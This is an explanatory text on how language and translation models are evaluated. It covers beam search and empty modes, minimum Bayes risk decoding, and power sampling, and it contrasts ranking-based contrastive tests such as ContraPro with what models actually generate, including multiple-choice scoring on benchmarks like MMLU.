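How often beam search misses the model's highest-scoring output depends largely on how many acceptable outputs there are. Stahlberg and colleagues used the same type of network for translation and for grammatical error correction, where usually only a few outputs are acceptable. In translation, quality peaked at a beam of four and then dropped sharply, and even a beam of 500 missed the highest-scoring output for more than 20 percent of sentences in every language pair. In grammar correction, beams wider than ten always found the highest-scoring output, and quality levelled off instead of dropping. That output held 40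 percent of the probability on average.

Beam search is still common when large language models translate. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, compared beam widths of one to seven across 124 target languages and found that the best width varied considerably. A wider beam can also prevent truncation. In *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026), a translation system for Nawatl, a Mexican language, sometimes stopped in the middle of a word with a beam of four. A beam of eight kept the complete word among the candidates long enough for it to outscore the fragment, and the observed truncations disappeared.

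### What pairs of similar length leave out

The two members of a contrastive pair are usually nearly the same length. If the twenty-token reference has a log-probability of −10.2 and a variant with the wrong pronoun has −13.2, the reference is 20 times as probable, and the model passes comfortably. But the empty translation, which the test does not include, is more probable than either, with a log-probability of −9.41.

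A test that compares two full sentences can also miss that a model scores truncated outputs higher. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. Their system's highest-scoring twelve-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a log-probability of −9.60. "Four people died" scored −9.22 and the empty translation −7.91. Changing "four" to "five" in the full sentence would show whether the model ranks the numbers correctly, but not that it gives a higher probability to translations that leave out the bombing.

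Adding the empty translation to the test as a third candidate would reveal the problem only if the tester summed the token scores. If the tester averaged them instead, the reference in the first example would score −0.51 and the empty translation −9.41, so the model would pass easily.

The short outputs do no harm as long as the decoder never finds them, but a much wider beam can make the system unusable.

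### Choosing the sample most like the others

If the mode is a poor choice and a single sample is a gamble, one can draw many samples and choose the one that agrees best with the rest. This is *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. It needs a utility function u that measures how similar two translations are. From S samples y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ˢ⁾, the program picks the candidate h with the highest average similarity:

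(1/S) · [u(y⁽¹⁾, h) + u(y⁽²⁾, h) + … + u(y⁽ˢ⁾, h)]

Suppose the four samples for the prototype sentence are "Er funktioniert", "Er läuft", "Es funktioniert" and an empty string. Each occurs once, so we can't choose between them by frequency. Let u be the share of words that two outputs have in common. "Er funktioniert" shares half its words with "Er läuft" and half with "Es funktioniert", for a total of 1.0. Those two score 0.5 each and the empty string scores 0, so the program returns "Er funktioniert".

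Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR, a measure of overlap with a reference that also gives credit for related words. The method scored 31.5 from English into German, compared with 20.5 for an average single sample and 34.9 for beam search. It beat beam search by 3.6 points into Nepali and 4.5 into Sinhala, two languages with little training data, but scored slightly below it from those languages into English. These comparisons somewhat favor the method, since METEOR was used both to choose the translations and to score them. The method also requires a lot of computation, because 30 samples require 900 comparisons and 60 would require 3,600.

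The choice of metric still matters in recent work. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) reports the largest BLEU gain with ten candidates, but the largest gain in COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, with three. The paper attributes this difference to a larger pool biasing the choice towards safe, common phrasing.

Choosing the sample most like the others can also select a wrong translation. If 64 percent of a model's translations use the wrong pronoun, the chosen one probably will too.

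### Large language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to LLaMA, Alpaca and Guanaco, language models with seven billion parameters each, more than 20 times as many as their translation system had. They prompted the models with 1,000 written instructions. LLaMA was a plain language model, and Alpaca and Guanaco were versions of it trained further on instructions and responses.

| Model | Task | Empty modes |
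|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation model | Translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained further on short stories | Completing a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% |

So a larger model did not remove the problem, but training on full responses greatly reduced it. Other bad modes remained, as Alpaca's mode was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 of the 1,000 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. The prompts for which LLaMA's mode was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer, which fits the comparison between translation and grammar correction. These models date from 2023 and are small by current standards.

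Some good outputs did have high probability. When Yoshida and colleagues guided LLaMA's beam search with a classifier trained to recognise acceptable responses, human raters preferred the result 55 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for ordinary beam search.

People who sample from a model seldom encounter its mode. A low temperature favours probable tokens, but it does not change this much because it acts on one token at a time. In the German–English example, the end marker had a probability of about 0.00008 in the first position. If the most probable first word has a probability of 0.4, it is about 4,900 times as probable as the end marker. A temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio to about 24 million, which makes an empty output even rarer.

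Sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs has the opposite effect. Squaring them would turn the empty translation's lead over the reference from 2.2 to 1 into 4.9 to 1. Researchers have recently begun using such sharpening to improve reasoning. The *power distribution* raises the probability of every complete output to a power, such as four, and rescales the results to sum to one. As the power grows, the distribution concentrates on the mode. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled approximately from this distribution and got reasoning results about as good as those of a leading reinforcement learning method, without any training.

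This only appears to contradict the 2019 findings. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) showed in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that samplers of this kind do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In practice, the samplers keep the most probable of the candidates they happen to generate. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the distribution more closely, the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers. The approximate samplers had avoided this because they were inaccurate, just as narrow beams had protected translation systems.

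The version of the model trained to follow instructions did not collapse. It solved 78.4 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems after the extra training, compared with 75.4 percent when Talwar and colleagues only lowered the temperature to 0.25. They suggest that a model needs a strong tendency to give answers of the right length, which training on chats provides.

Somewhat favoring more probable outputs can help greatly. On the same problems, lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised the plain model's score from 39.0 to 63.1 percent. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token raised it further, to 67.2 percent, but choosing by total log-probability gave only 62.6 percent.

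Searching by a model's own probabilities has problems besides length bias. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran a beam search over whole reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long. They scored candidates by perplexity, which averages over tokens and so doesn't automatically favor short texts. Widening the beam from one to four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of two others by 3.9 and 5.4 points. They argue that perplexity is a noisy guide to correctness, so having more wrong candidates makes it more likely that one scores well by luck. When they replaced perplexity with a separate model trained to judge whether each step was correct, the same widening raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

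## Do translation systems that pass contrastive tests produce the right words?

Translation systems that pass contrastive tests do not always produce the right words. Two English–German systems scored almost the same, 76.5 and 77.9 percent, on a test in which they ranked ready-made translations that differed in their pronouns. When they produced their own translations, one wrote the right pronoun in 47.8 percent of the harder cases and the other in 70.5 percent. Ranking tests can also overstate a system's errors by pointing to mistakes it almost never makes when it translates.

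### The pronoun test

Both systems were tested on ContraPro, the pronoun test by Müller and colleagues. Its 12,000 items come from film and television subtitles. As in the bat example, the German pronoun for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to, its *antecedent*. A program searched for subtitle pairs in which it could match both the pronouns and their antecedents between the two languages. Müller and colleagues then drew 4,000 items at random for each German pronoun. When they substituted a wrong pronoun, they also changed possessives to match where necessary, because a model easily rejects an ungrammatical sentence.

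Random guessing would score 33.3 percent. In 9,600 of the items the antecedent is in an earlier sentence, usually the one just before. A system that translates each sentence by itself cannot determine the gender in these cases. One such system scored 44 percent overall. It got 85 percent of the "es" items right, but only 31 percent of the "sie" items and 17 percent of the "er" items, because "es" is by far the most common translation.

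The best system with access to the previous sentence scored 60 percent on the test. Its BLEU score on the same sentences was only 0.7 points higher, so the improvement was clear on the test but barely visible in a general measure of quality. As they warned, though, a pass does not mean that the system would produce the reference translation.

### Translating first, then looking for the pronoun

*Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) turned ContraPro into a test of generation. The system translates the English passage, and a program searches its translation of the relevant sentence for pronouns. An item counts as correct if that translation contains the right pronoun and neither of the wrong ones.

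They compared several systems with the same architecture and the same two pools of training data. One pool held translations collected from the web. The other held German texts that a machine had translated into English to make training pairs, a technique called *back-translation*. The systems differed in whether each pool supplied passages of several sentences or only single sentences. A model can learn from the passages how pronouns depend on earlier nouns.

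The system with passages from both pools scored 76.5 percent by ranking and 47.8 percent by generation. The system with passages from only the back-translated pool scored 77.9 and 70.5 percent. I will not subtract the generation scores from the ranking scores here.

The ranking scores cover all 12,000 items, while the generation scores cover only the 9,600 whose antecedent is in an earlier sentence, and those are harder.

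A separate breakdown allows a rough correction. When the antecedent was in the same sentence as the pronoun, the two systems generated the correct pronoun 74.3 and 73.2 percent of the time. Weighting these easier items and the harder ones by their numbers gives generation scores of about 53 and 71 percent for the whole test. The first system's generation score is still far below its ranking score, while the gap for the second is much smaller.

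The first system wrote "es" too often, much like a system that sees one sentence at a time. When the antecedent was in an earlier sentence, it got 94.3 percent of the "es" items right, but only 29.9 percent of the "sie" items and 20.7 percent of the "er" items. The back-translation system got 88.8, 64.7 and 58.8 percent, respectively.

### Supplying the German text before the pronoun

Even with matching items, ranking and generation differ in more than the prefix. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt therefore ran a cleaner comparison using *forced decoding*, which sets the start of the output to a given text and lets the model generate the rest. They fixed the German up to the word before the pronoun, then searched for the right pronoun in the same way on the same items.

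| Source of multi-sentence passages | Ranking, all items | Free translation, harder items | Forced up to the pronoun, harder items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web translations | 71.6% | 41.9% | 67.5% |
| Both pools | 76.5% | 47.8% | 72.2% |
| Back-translations | 77.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

The last two columns can be compared directly. The system trained on passages from both pools did slightly better than the back-translation system when given the reference prefix, but far worse without it. Its score was 24.4 points higher with the prefix, so in at least 2,300 items it got the pronoun right after the reference prefix but not in its own translation. The model and the English input were the same in both cases, so the German prefix caused the difference.

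The results for French were similar. Forcing raised the scores of the two systems trained on web passages from 60.4 to 72.0 percent and from 62.5 to 74.7 percent. It lowered the back-translation system's score from 77.3 to 75.7 percent. In the ranking test, all three had scored between 94 and 96 percent. Even a system trained only on single sentences scored 93.1 percent in that test when given whole passages.

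The forced text includes both the earlier sentences and the start of the current one, so the experiment doesn't show which part helps. The earlier sentences contain the German noun, with its gender. The start of the current sentence leads to a point where a pronoun fits and rules out many other phrasings.

The training data may explain why only some systems needed this help. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspect that the web translations include the output of other translation systems. Many such systems translate one sentence at a time, so their German would often have the wrong pronoun. A model trained on these passages might learn to assign higher probability to matching pronouns after text that reads as if a person wrote it, and to "es" after text that reads like machine output. Its own translations would read like machine output. This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment did not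 test it.

### What the search for a pronoun gets wrong

The generative test also has flaws. It marks good translations as wrong if they contain no personal pronoun, as with "Das funktioniert" for "It works". It can also credit a system for a pronoun that refers to something else. It requires "er" even when the system has translated "prototype" as "das Modell", which takes "es".

The matching also ignores capital letters, so it counts "Sie", the polite German word for "you", as "sie". A translation with a correct "er" therefore fails if it also contains "Sie", because the rule is that no wrong pronoun may appear.

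This problem is larger in other tests that require exact words. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt converted a Russian test in which the system must stay consistent in details such as polite or familiar address. Their best system scored 95.0 percent by ranking and 16.9 percent by generation. Much of this gap probably arises because the test requires particular words. Russian marks politeness on the verb, so a translation can have the right form of address and still fail because it uses a different verb.

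These flaws lower the scores of all systems, so they can hardly explain why one German system lost so much more than another. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt checked some outputs by hand and concluded that the large differences were real. In one of their examples, a translation uses the feminine noun "die Statue" but then refers to it with a masculine pronoun in "er war nicht da" ("it wasn't there"), an error that the choice of noun can't explain.

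COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, shows the same pattern. On the ContraPro sentences, the back-translation system scored 32.4 and the system with passages from both pools scored 27.8. The gap was much smaller, 34.7 to 33.9, on the sentences that come right after them in the subtitles, where ambiguous pronouns are probably rarer.

### How often the two kinds of test agree

Ranking scores can still be of some use for comparing translation systems. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained ten English–German models with 146 million to 977 million parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the ranking score rose from 65.2 to 75.5 percent and the generation score from 58.4 to 69.4 percent, with only small exceptions along the way.

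Herold and Ney (2023), in *Improving Long Context Document-Level Machine Translation*, found similar agreement when they compared the ranking scores of five systems trained on subtitles with an F1 score for the pronouns in the systems' own translations. F1 combines the share of the reference's pronouns that the translation contains with the share of the translation's pronouns that match the reference. The systems came in the same order on both measures. The system without context came last, with a ranking score of 45.8 percent and an F1 score of 40.3, and the best system scored 83.9 percent and 66.5.

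Ranking and generation scores agree less when systems differ in their training data or in how they choose pronouns. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained another back-translation system on public data alone. It scored higher than their original one on ranking (83.4 percent against 77.9) but lower on generation (64.3 against 70.5).

For example, Petrick, Herold and colleagues (2023), in *Document-Level Language Models for Machine Translation*, used a language model to correct the pronouns in the output of a small news translation system that translated each sentence separately. After each translation, a program made copies with "er", "sie" and "es" in place of the pronoun, and the language model chose the copy that best fit the preceding sentences.

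| System | ContraPro ranking | Pronoun F1 in its own translations |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.0% | 45.1 |
| Single sentences, pronouns corrected afterwards | 65.7% | 48.0 |
| With back-translated passages | 56.5% | 48.7 |
| With translated documents | 67.9% | 55.9 |

The correction added 16.7 points to the ranking score but only 2.9 to the F1 score. The language model often favored the right pronoun, but the translations were poor and frequently contained no pronoun to correct. This never happens in the ranking test, because every reference contains the pronoun. The system trained with back-translated passages scored 9.2 points lower than the corrected one on the ranking test, but its own translations were slightly better on pronouns.

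### Language models as translators

Large language models have the same problem and a stranger one. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) tested open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on both versions of ContraPro, using items with the antecedent one to five sentences back. The prompt contained the five preceding sentences with their reference translations. For comparison, they trained a small conventional translation system on transcripts of talks.

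| System | Target language | Ranking | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation system | German | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| TowerInstruct 13B | German | 59.9% | 32.2% |
| Small translation system | French | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| TowerBase 7B | French | 88.1% | 36.3% |
| TowerInstruct 13B | French | 13.8% | 40.4% |
| EuroLLM 9B | French | 13.2% | 36.7% |

The Tower models are versions of Llama 2 adapted for translation. In German, TowerInstruct matched the small system when tested by ranking but scored 24 points lower when tested by generation. General translation quality does not explain the difference, because TowerInstruct translated ordinary talks better, with a COMET score of 85.6 against 75.4. Its prompt also included the reference translation of the earlier sentences, which showed the noun's gender, but this was not enough to make it write the right pronoun.

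In French, several models scored much lower by ranking than by generation. Guessing would get 50 percent in the ranking test, because each item has only one variant. A model that always favoured the masculine would also get about 50 percent, because the items are divided evenly among "il", "elle", "ils" and "elles". To score 13.8 percent, a model would have to usually favour the wrong gender for both masculine and feminine pronouns. I would look for a technical cause in the scoring before believing that.

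Mohammed and Niculae describe the ranking results as surprising. They note that their generation score misses correct pronouns in unexpected positions, and that every model except the small one may have been trained on ContraPro.

More recent work often replaces either scoring or generation with another task. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) gave twelve models pairs of French translations that differed in a pronoun or another context-dependent word. The models read both translations and wrote down which was correct, rather than scoring them. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second option. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose correctly on 90 percent of the pronoun items with a simple prompt and 97 percent when asked to reason step by step.

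The same models also translated the sentences, but Ataee and colleagues graded these translations with general measures such as BLEU and COMET. With reasoning, GPT-4o's BLEU score rose from 49 to 54, while its COMET score stayed at 0.91. Neither score measures how often the translations used the right pronoun. A strong model may well write the pronoun it would choose in a contrastive test, but these results cannot confirm that.

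Researchers also still use ranking tests. In 2026, Maka and colleagues applied the German and French versions of ContraPro. They converted other items from ctxPro without checking that each replacement was grammatically plausible, and relied on the number of variants per item to keep the test difficult.

### Errors that systems almost never make

In the German experiments, the reference prefix made systems look better than they were. Vamvas and Sennrich found that systems can also look worse than they are when tested for errors they hardly ever make. One such error was replacing a noun with "Ding" ("thing"), as people do in casual speech when they can't think of a word. The other was using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, as in "seit des Tags" instead of "seit dem Tag" ("since the day"), a mistake people make when they try to sound correct. For comparison, Vamvas and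 Sennrich also tested for two errors that translation systems do make, dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

They tested large models and small *distilled* models, which had learned from the large models' translations instead of human ones. In one item, the English sentence is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." The human reference uses "Gremium" for the committee and "Personalie" for the appointment. Both are good German, but a distilled model preferred the more common "Ausschuss" and "Ernennung". It gave these scores:

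| German version | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| The model's own translation | −0.09 |
| Human reference | −3.61 |
| Human reference with "Ding" for "Personalie" | −2.34 |
| Machine-written reference | −0.09 |
| Machine-written reference with "Ding" for "Ernennung" | −1.25 |

The model fails the human-written pair because it assigns "Personalie" an even lower probability than "Ding", but its own translation contains neither word. The model easily passes with the machine-written reference, which came from a commercial system and is identical to the model's own translation.

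Vamvas and Sennrich call the average lead of a system's own translations over the higher-scoring member of each pair the *distributional discrepancy* of a test set. For n items:

discrepancy = (1/n) · Σ [ score(own translation) − max(score(correct), score(incorrect)) ]

In the example, the human-written pair contributes −0.09 − (−2.34) = 2.25 and the machine-written pair contributes 0. The measure is meant for comparing test sets on a single model, because scores from different models may not be on the same scale.

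Pairs built from the output of commercial systems, which cut the discrepancy from about 1.3 to 0.3 for the large models, cut it from about 2.7 to 0.7 for the distilled models in the test for "un-". Accuracy rose for every kind of error:

| Tested error | Large models, human-written pairs | Large models, machine-written pairs | Distilled models, human-written pairs | Distilled models, machine-written pairs |
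|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Dropped "un-" | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

In practice, the distilled models very rarely use the wrong genitive, although their results on the human-written pairs would predict the error in about 9 percent of such sentences. The human-written pairs also exaggerated the difference between the models. On dropped negation, the distilled models trailed the large ones by 15.7 points with human-written pairs and 2.8 points with machine-written pairs. The models' BLEU scores differed by only 1.6 points.

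Part of the improvement may come from easier items. Vamvas and Sennrich kept a machine translation only if they could check it automatically against the human reference or its variant. This cut the number of items for "un-" from 408 to 180 and for the genitive from 3,404 to 635. Machine translations also tend to avoid difficult constructions. The human translation of "Why did Judah lose its land and temple?" used "mitsamt" ("along with"), which requires the dative, while the machine translation used "und" ("and"), which doesn't require a particular case.

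Vamvas and Sennrich consider this an advantage, because the tested system would probably avoid the same constructions. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the system's translations. But it means the rise from 78.3 to 93.9 percent reflects both more familiar wording and a different selection of sentences. The comparison of free and forced decoding avoids this problem because it uses the same items throughout.

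### When ranking overstates and when it understates

Human-written German helped the systems in ContraPro but hurt them in the tests by Vamvas and Sennrich, because the correct choice depends on different things in each. The correct pronoun depends on a noun that the system has to translate first and on a sentence structure in which a pronoun fits. The reference translation supplies both, which helps a system that would have got either one wrong on its own, so the ranking score tends to be too high.

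By contrast, the English word "unexpectedly" already contains the negative prefix. The preceding German text adds little that the system needs, but it may contain wording the system would never produce. The model then compares two sentences it finds improbable, and a rare but correct word can score lower than an error. In such cases the ranking score tends to be too low, especially for distilled models, which are trained on little or no human-written German.

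Both effects can occur in the same item. A reference may supply the gender of a noun and also use an unusual verb, so the ranking score could be too high or too low. In the French results for language models, it was too high for some models and apparently too low for others on the same sentences.

For some uses, the human-written prefix is the right one to test. In interactive translation, a person types or corrects the beginning of a sentence and the system continues it. Other systems have to include prescribed technical terms. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend human-written pairs for these uses, and a distilled model's score of 78.3 percent on dropped negation would be a reason for concern there.

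## Do language models give the same answers when scored and when generating?

Language models often give different answers when scored and when generating. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in several ways. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, LLaMA-2-70B-chat generated its highest-scoring answer for 84.5 percent of the questions. LLaMA-1-7B, a smaller and older model, did so for 25.2 percent, about the rate expected if both answers were picked at random from the four options.

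### Four procedures with one name

Researchers use "accuracy" for the results of at least four procedures. An example question is "What is the second most common element in the solar system?", where helium is the correct option and oxygen is one of the wrong ones.

1. *Full-text scoring*, also called cloze scoring: a program appends each option to the question separately and computes its log-probability. The highest-scoring option counts as the model's answer. The model never sees the options side by side.
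2. *Letter scoring*: the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the program compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token.
3. *Generated choice*: the prompt lists the options, the model writes a reply, and the program looks for the option that the reply names.
4. *Free answer*: the prompt contains only the question. The model writes an answer, and a person or a second model decides whether it is correct.

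Lyu and colleagues use this question as an example. Helium gets the highest score, but the model's free reply is oxygen, followed by an explanation of how common oxygen is in the Earth's crust.

The choice of procedure now depends largely on the kind of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties, uses full-text scoring for *base models*, which have learned only to continue text. It divides each option's log-probability by the option's length in bytes. For instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, it uses a generated choice. The model may write up to 2,048 tokens, and a program searches the reply for the answer. Closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also tested this way, with reasoning switched on. Letter scoring straight after the question would leave no room for that reasoning.

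Testers of closed models may have to rely on generated answers because they cannot get the probabilities needed for scoring. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for chat models. OpenAI also restricted access to the probabilities of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Accuracies on the same benchmark can therefore come from scoring for a base model and from generation for a chat model.

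Even the two scoring procedures, letter scoring and full-text scoring, can give very different results. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, applied both to eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than two billion parameters. One of their tests, HaluEval, pairs a correct answer with a made-up one and always lists the correct one first. With letter scoring, SmolLM2-135M got 97.5 percent right, but only 0.5 percent when they reversed the order. The model almost always chose the first option, so its average over both orders was 49 percent, about chance. Full-text scoring, which doesn't depend on the order of the options, gave 47.6 percent.

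Letter scoring sometimes works better than scoring full texts, as it did for four of the eight models on a set of easy science questions. But reversing the order of the options left the chosen answer unchanged in only 45 percent of cases, averaged over all models and datasets.

Whether a change to a model seems to help can also depend on the scoring procedure. Abbas and colleagues studied *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. For SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, quantizing to four bits raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they averaged the log-probabilities over tokens and by 0.8 points when they summed them. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points when they scored answer letters with the options in their original order. Across 64 such comparisons, the changes measured with full texts and with letters had a correlation of 0.10. The correlation could have been about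 0.77 if measurement noise were the only source of disagreement.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

Lyu and colleagues compared generated choices with two kinds of scoring. One was letter scoring. The other was a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options and the program then scores the full text of each. These are some of their results on MMLU:

| Model | Same answer, letter and generated | Same answer, full text and generated | Accuracy, generated | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, full text |
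|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 25.2% | 23.9% | 37.1% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 64.9% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 59.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 76.2% | 67.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5% | 71.6% | 55.5% | 56.6% | 61.2% |

LLaMA-2-13B-chat had nearly the same accuracy when scored by letter (48.5 percent) as when generating (47.0 percent), but it gave different answers to almost a quarter of the questions. The accuracies were close because the model got nearly as many questions right only when generating as only when scored. On the other questions where its answers differed, both were wrong. Similar accuracies therefore don't show that the two procedures are interchangeable.

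The direction of the error depends on the test. On MMLU, full-text scoring gave higher accuracy than generation for nine of the ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers, it gave lower accuracy for seven of the ten. For example, LLaMA-2-7B-chat got 60.5 percent right when generating and 27.0 percent when scored by full text. One possible reason is that some of the wrong options are familiar sayings, such as "You can't teach an old dog new tricks", which are probable strings of words whether or not they are true.

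Training on instructions usually increased agreement between letter scoring and generation. Agreement was 8 to 17 points higher in the chat versions of the three sizes of LLaMA-2 than in the base versions, but 4 points lower for Mistral-7B after instruction training. Adding solved examples to the scoring prompt, a common way to raise accuracy, made the scores agree less with the answers the models generated without examples.

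All ten models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In the MMLU and TruthfulQA examples that Lyu and colleagues print, the written reply also gives one of the listed letters. The comparison is therefore mostly between scored and generated multiple-choice answers, and free-form answers could differ more from the scored ones.

### The same sentences, scored and continued

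Subramonian and colleagues' study of misgendering is a closer comparison because it converts each test into the other form. It covers six models and three datasets, and each dataset was designed for only one of the methods. Scoring and generation conflicted on 20.2 percent of items.

An item from the dataset MISGENDERED states that Aamari's pronouns are "xe/xem/xyrs" and that Aamari was very stoic. The next sentence has a blank before "rarely showed any emotion". In the original scoring test, a program fills the blank with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" and takes the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. For a generation test, Subramonian and colleagues cut the text off just before the blank and let the model continue. The first pronoun in the continuation counts as its answer. In a second version, they kept the whole sentence, with the correct pronoun filled in, and let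 the model continue after it.

They converted the dataset TANGO in the opposite direction, from generation to scoring. TANGO gives a model an opening to continue, such as "Jaime is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film". One model continued with "In 2017, she played the role of the main character". For the scoring test, they shortened the model's continuation until it contained a single pronoun, replaced that pronoun with a blank, and compared the scores of the possible pronouns in the blank.

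The correlation between scoring and generation differed greatly between the two conversions. On MISGENDERED, it was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun, ranging from −0.05 to 0.18. On TANGO, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

Much of the difference probably comes from where the sentences originated. People wrote the MISGENDERED sentences, and Subramonian and colleagues suspect that the models would rarely produce them. The tested models generated the TANGO sentences, including the words before the pronoun. Similarly, scores from contrastive translation tests were more informative when the wording was close to the system's own.

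The methods conflicted on 24.2 percent of items for "xe", more often than on average. This matters in practice because models most often misgender people who use rare pronouns.

### How 80 percent agreement can mean no correlation

If scoring and generation conflict on 20.2 percent of items, they agree on 79.8 percent. The correlation between them can still be zero, because two methods that are both usually right will often agree by chance.

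Suppose each method finds the model correct on 90 of 100 items, and the two results have nothing to do with each other. Both are then right on 81 items (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and both wrong on 1, which makes 82 percent agreement. The measure of correlation that Subramonian and colleagues used, the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, is

(a·d − b·c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where a is the number of items on which both methods find the model right, b and c are the numbers on which only one does, and d is the number on which neither does. In this example it is (81 × 1 − 9 × 9) / 900 = 0. The second row below has the same agreement but a lower accuracy:

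| Accuracy by each method | Both right | Only scoring right | Only generation right | Both wrong | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 50% | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 | 82% | 0.64 |

In the second case, a model has an 82 percent chance of generating the correct answer to an item it passes when scored, and an 18 percent chance if it fails. In the first case, the chance is 90 percent either way, so the scoring result for an item doesn't help predict what the model will write there. In the study's extreme case, Mixtral-8x22B scored the correct pronoun highest on every "xe" item in MISGENDERED, so a correlation between its scoring and generation results could not be calculated for those items.

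The overall score can still be useful when the correlation is zero. In the first row, both methods put the model's accuracy at 90 percent. Chance may also explain some of the lack of correlation, since the comparison used one sampled continuation per item. If a model had the same 90 percent chance of using the right pronoun on every item, no test could predict which items it would get wrong. Subramonian and colleagues found that repeated samples for the same item often differed, especially for "xe".

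They also read 2,400 of the continuations and found behaviour that neither automatic method could detect. Models often repeated the person's name or occupation instead of using pronouns, and Llama-70B did this particularly often for "xe". Some continuations misgendered the person only after the first pronoun, and others used a different pronoun for a different person. When the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his", some models still wrote that Elizabeth was a girl.

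### Choosing from a list and answering without one

Much recent work compares the answers models choose from given options with the answers they write freely. The model generates text in both cases, so these experiments test whether it can recognise an answer it would not have produced, not what probabilities it assigns to given texts. The problem is still related to scoring, because in both scoring and choosing, someone other than the model supplies the correct answer.

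In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) first measured how much the answer options alone reveal about the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU it got 39 percent right, compared with 25 percent from guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it got 41 percent, compared with 10 percent from guessing. It got 83 percent on a revised version of TruthfulQA with two options. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about pictures, it got 51 percent without the picture or the question.

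These figures show that correct and incorrect options differ in ways a program can learn, but not that other models rely on those differences when they also see the question. Without the special training, the same Qwen3-4B got 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Their alternative, *answer matching*, grades free answers. The tested model is given only the question. A second model is then given the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, and checks whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. This is usually easier than judging whether a reply is correct without a reference answer.

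Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free-form answers exactly. They measured how well the methods agreed using *Scott's π*, which corrects for chance agreement: unrelated methods score about 0 and identical methods score 1.

| How to grade Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with the exact check |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
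| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model matches the answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer to the reference | 0.98 |

In 85 percent of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model got the problem right with options and wrong without them. The choice of method also changed the ranking of several models on other benchmarks. But answer matching requires a question specific enough that the only correct answer is the reference or a paraphrase of it.

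More recent models show the same gap. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, asked questions about recordings between ten minutes and almost three hours long. Each of 1,080 questions came in two forms, with four options and without any. The free answers received a score between 0 and 1 from a list of criteria. For five closed models from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen families, the results fell into these groups:

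| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Right with options, free answer good (0.8 or more) | 21% |
| Right with options, free answer bad (0.2 or less) | 19% |
| Wrong with options, free answer good | 6% |
| Wrong with options, free answer bad | 15% |
| Free answer partly right | about 39% |

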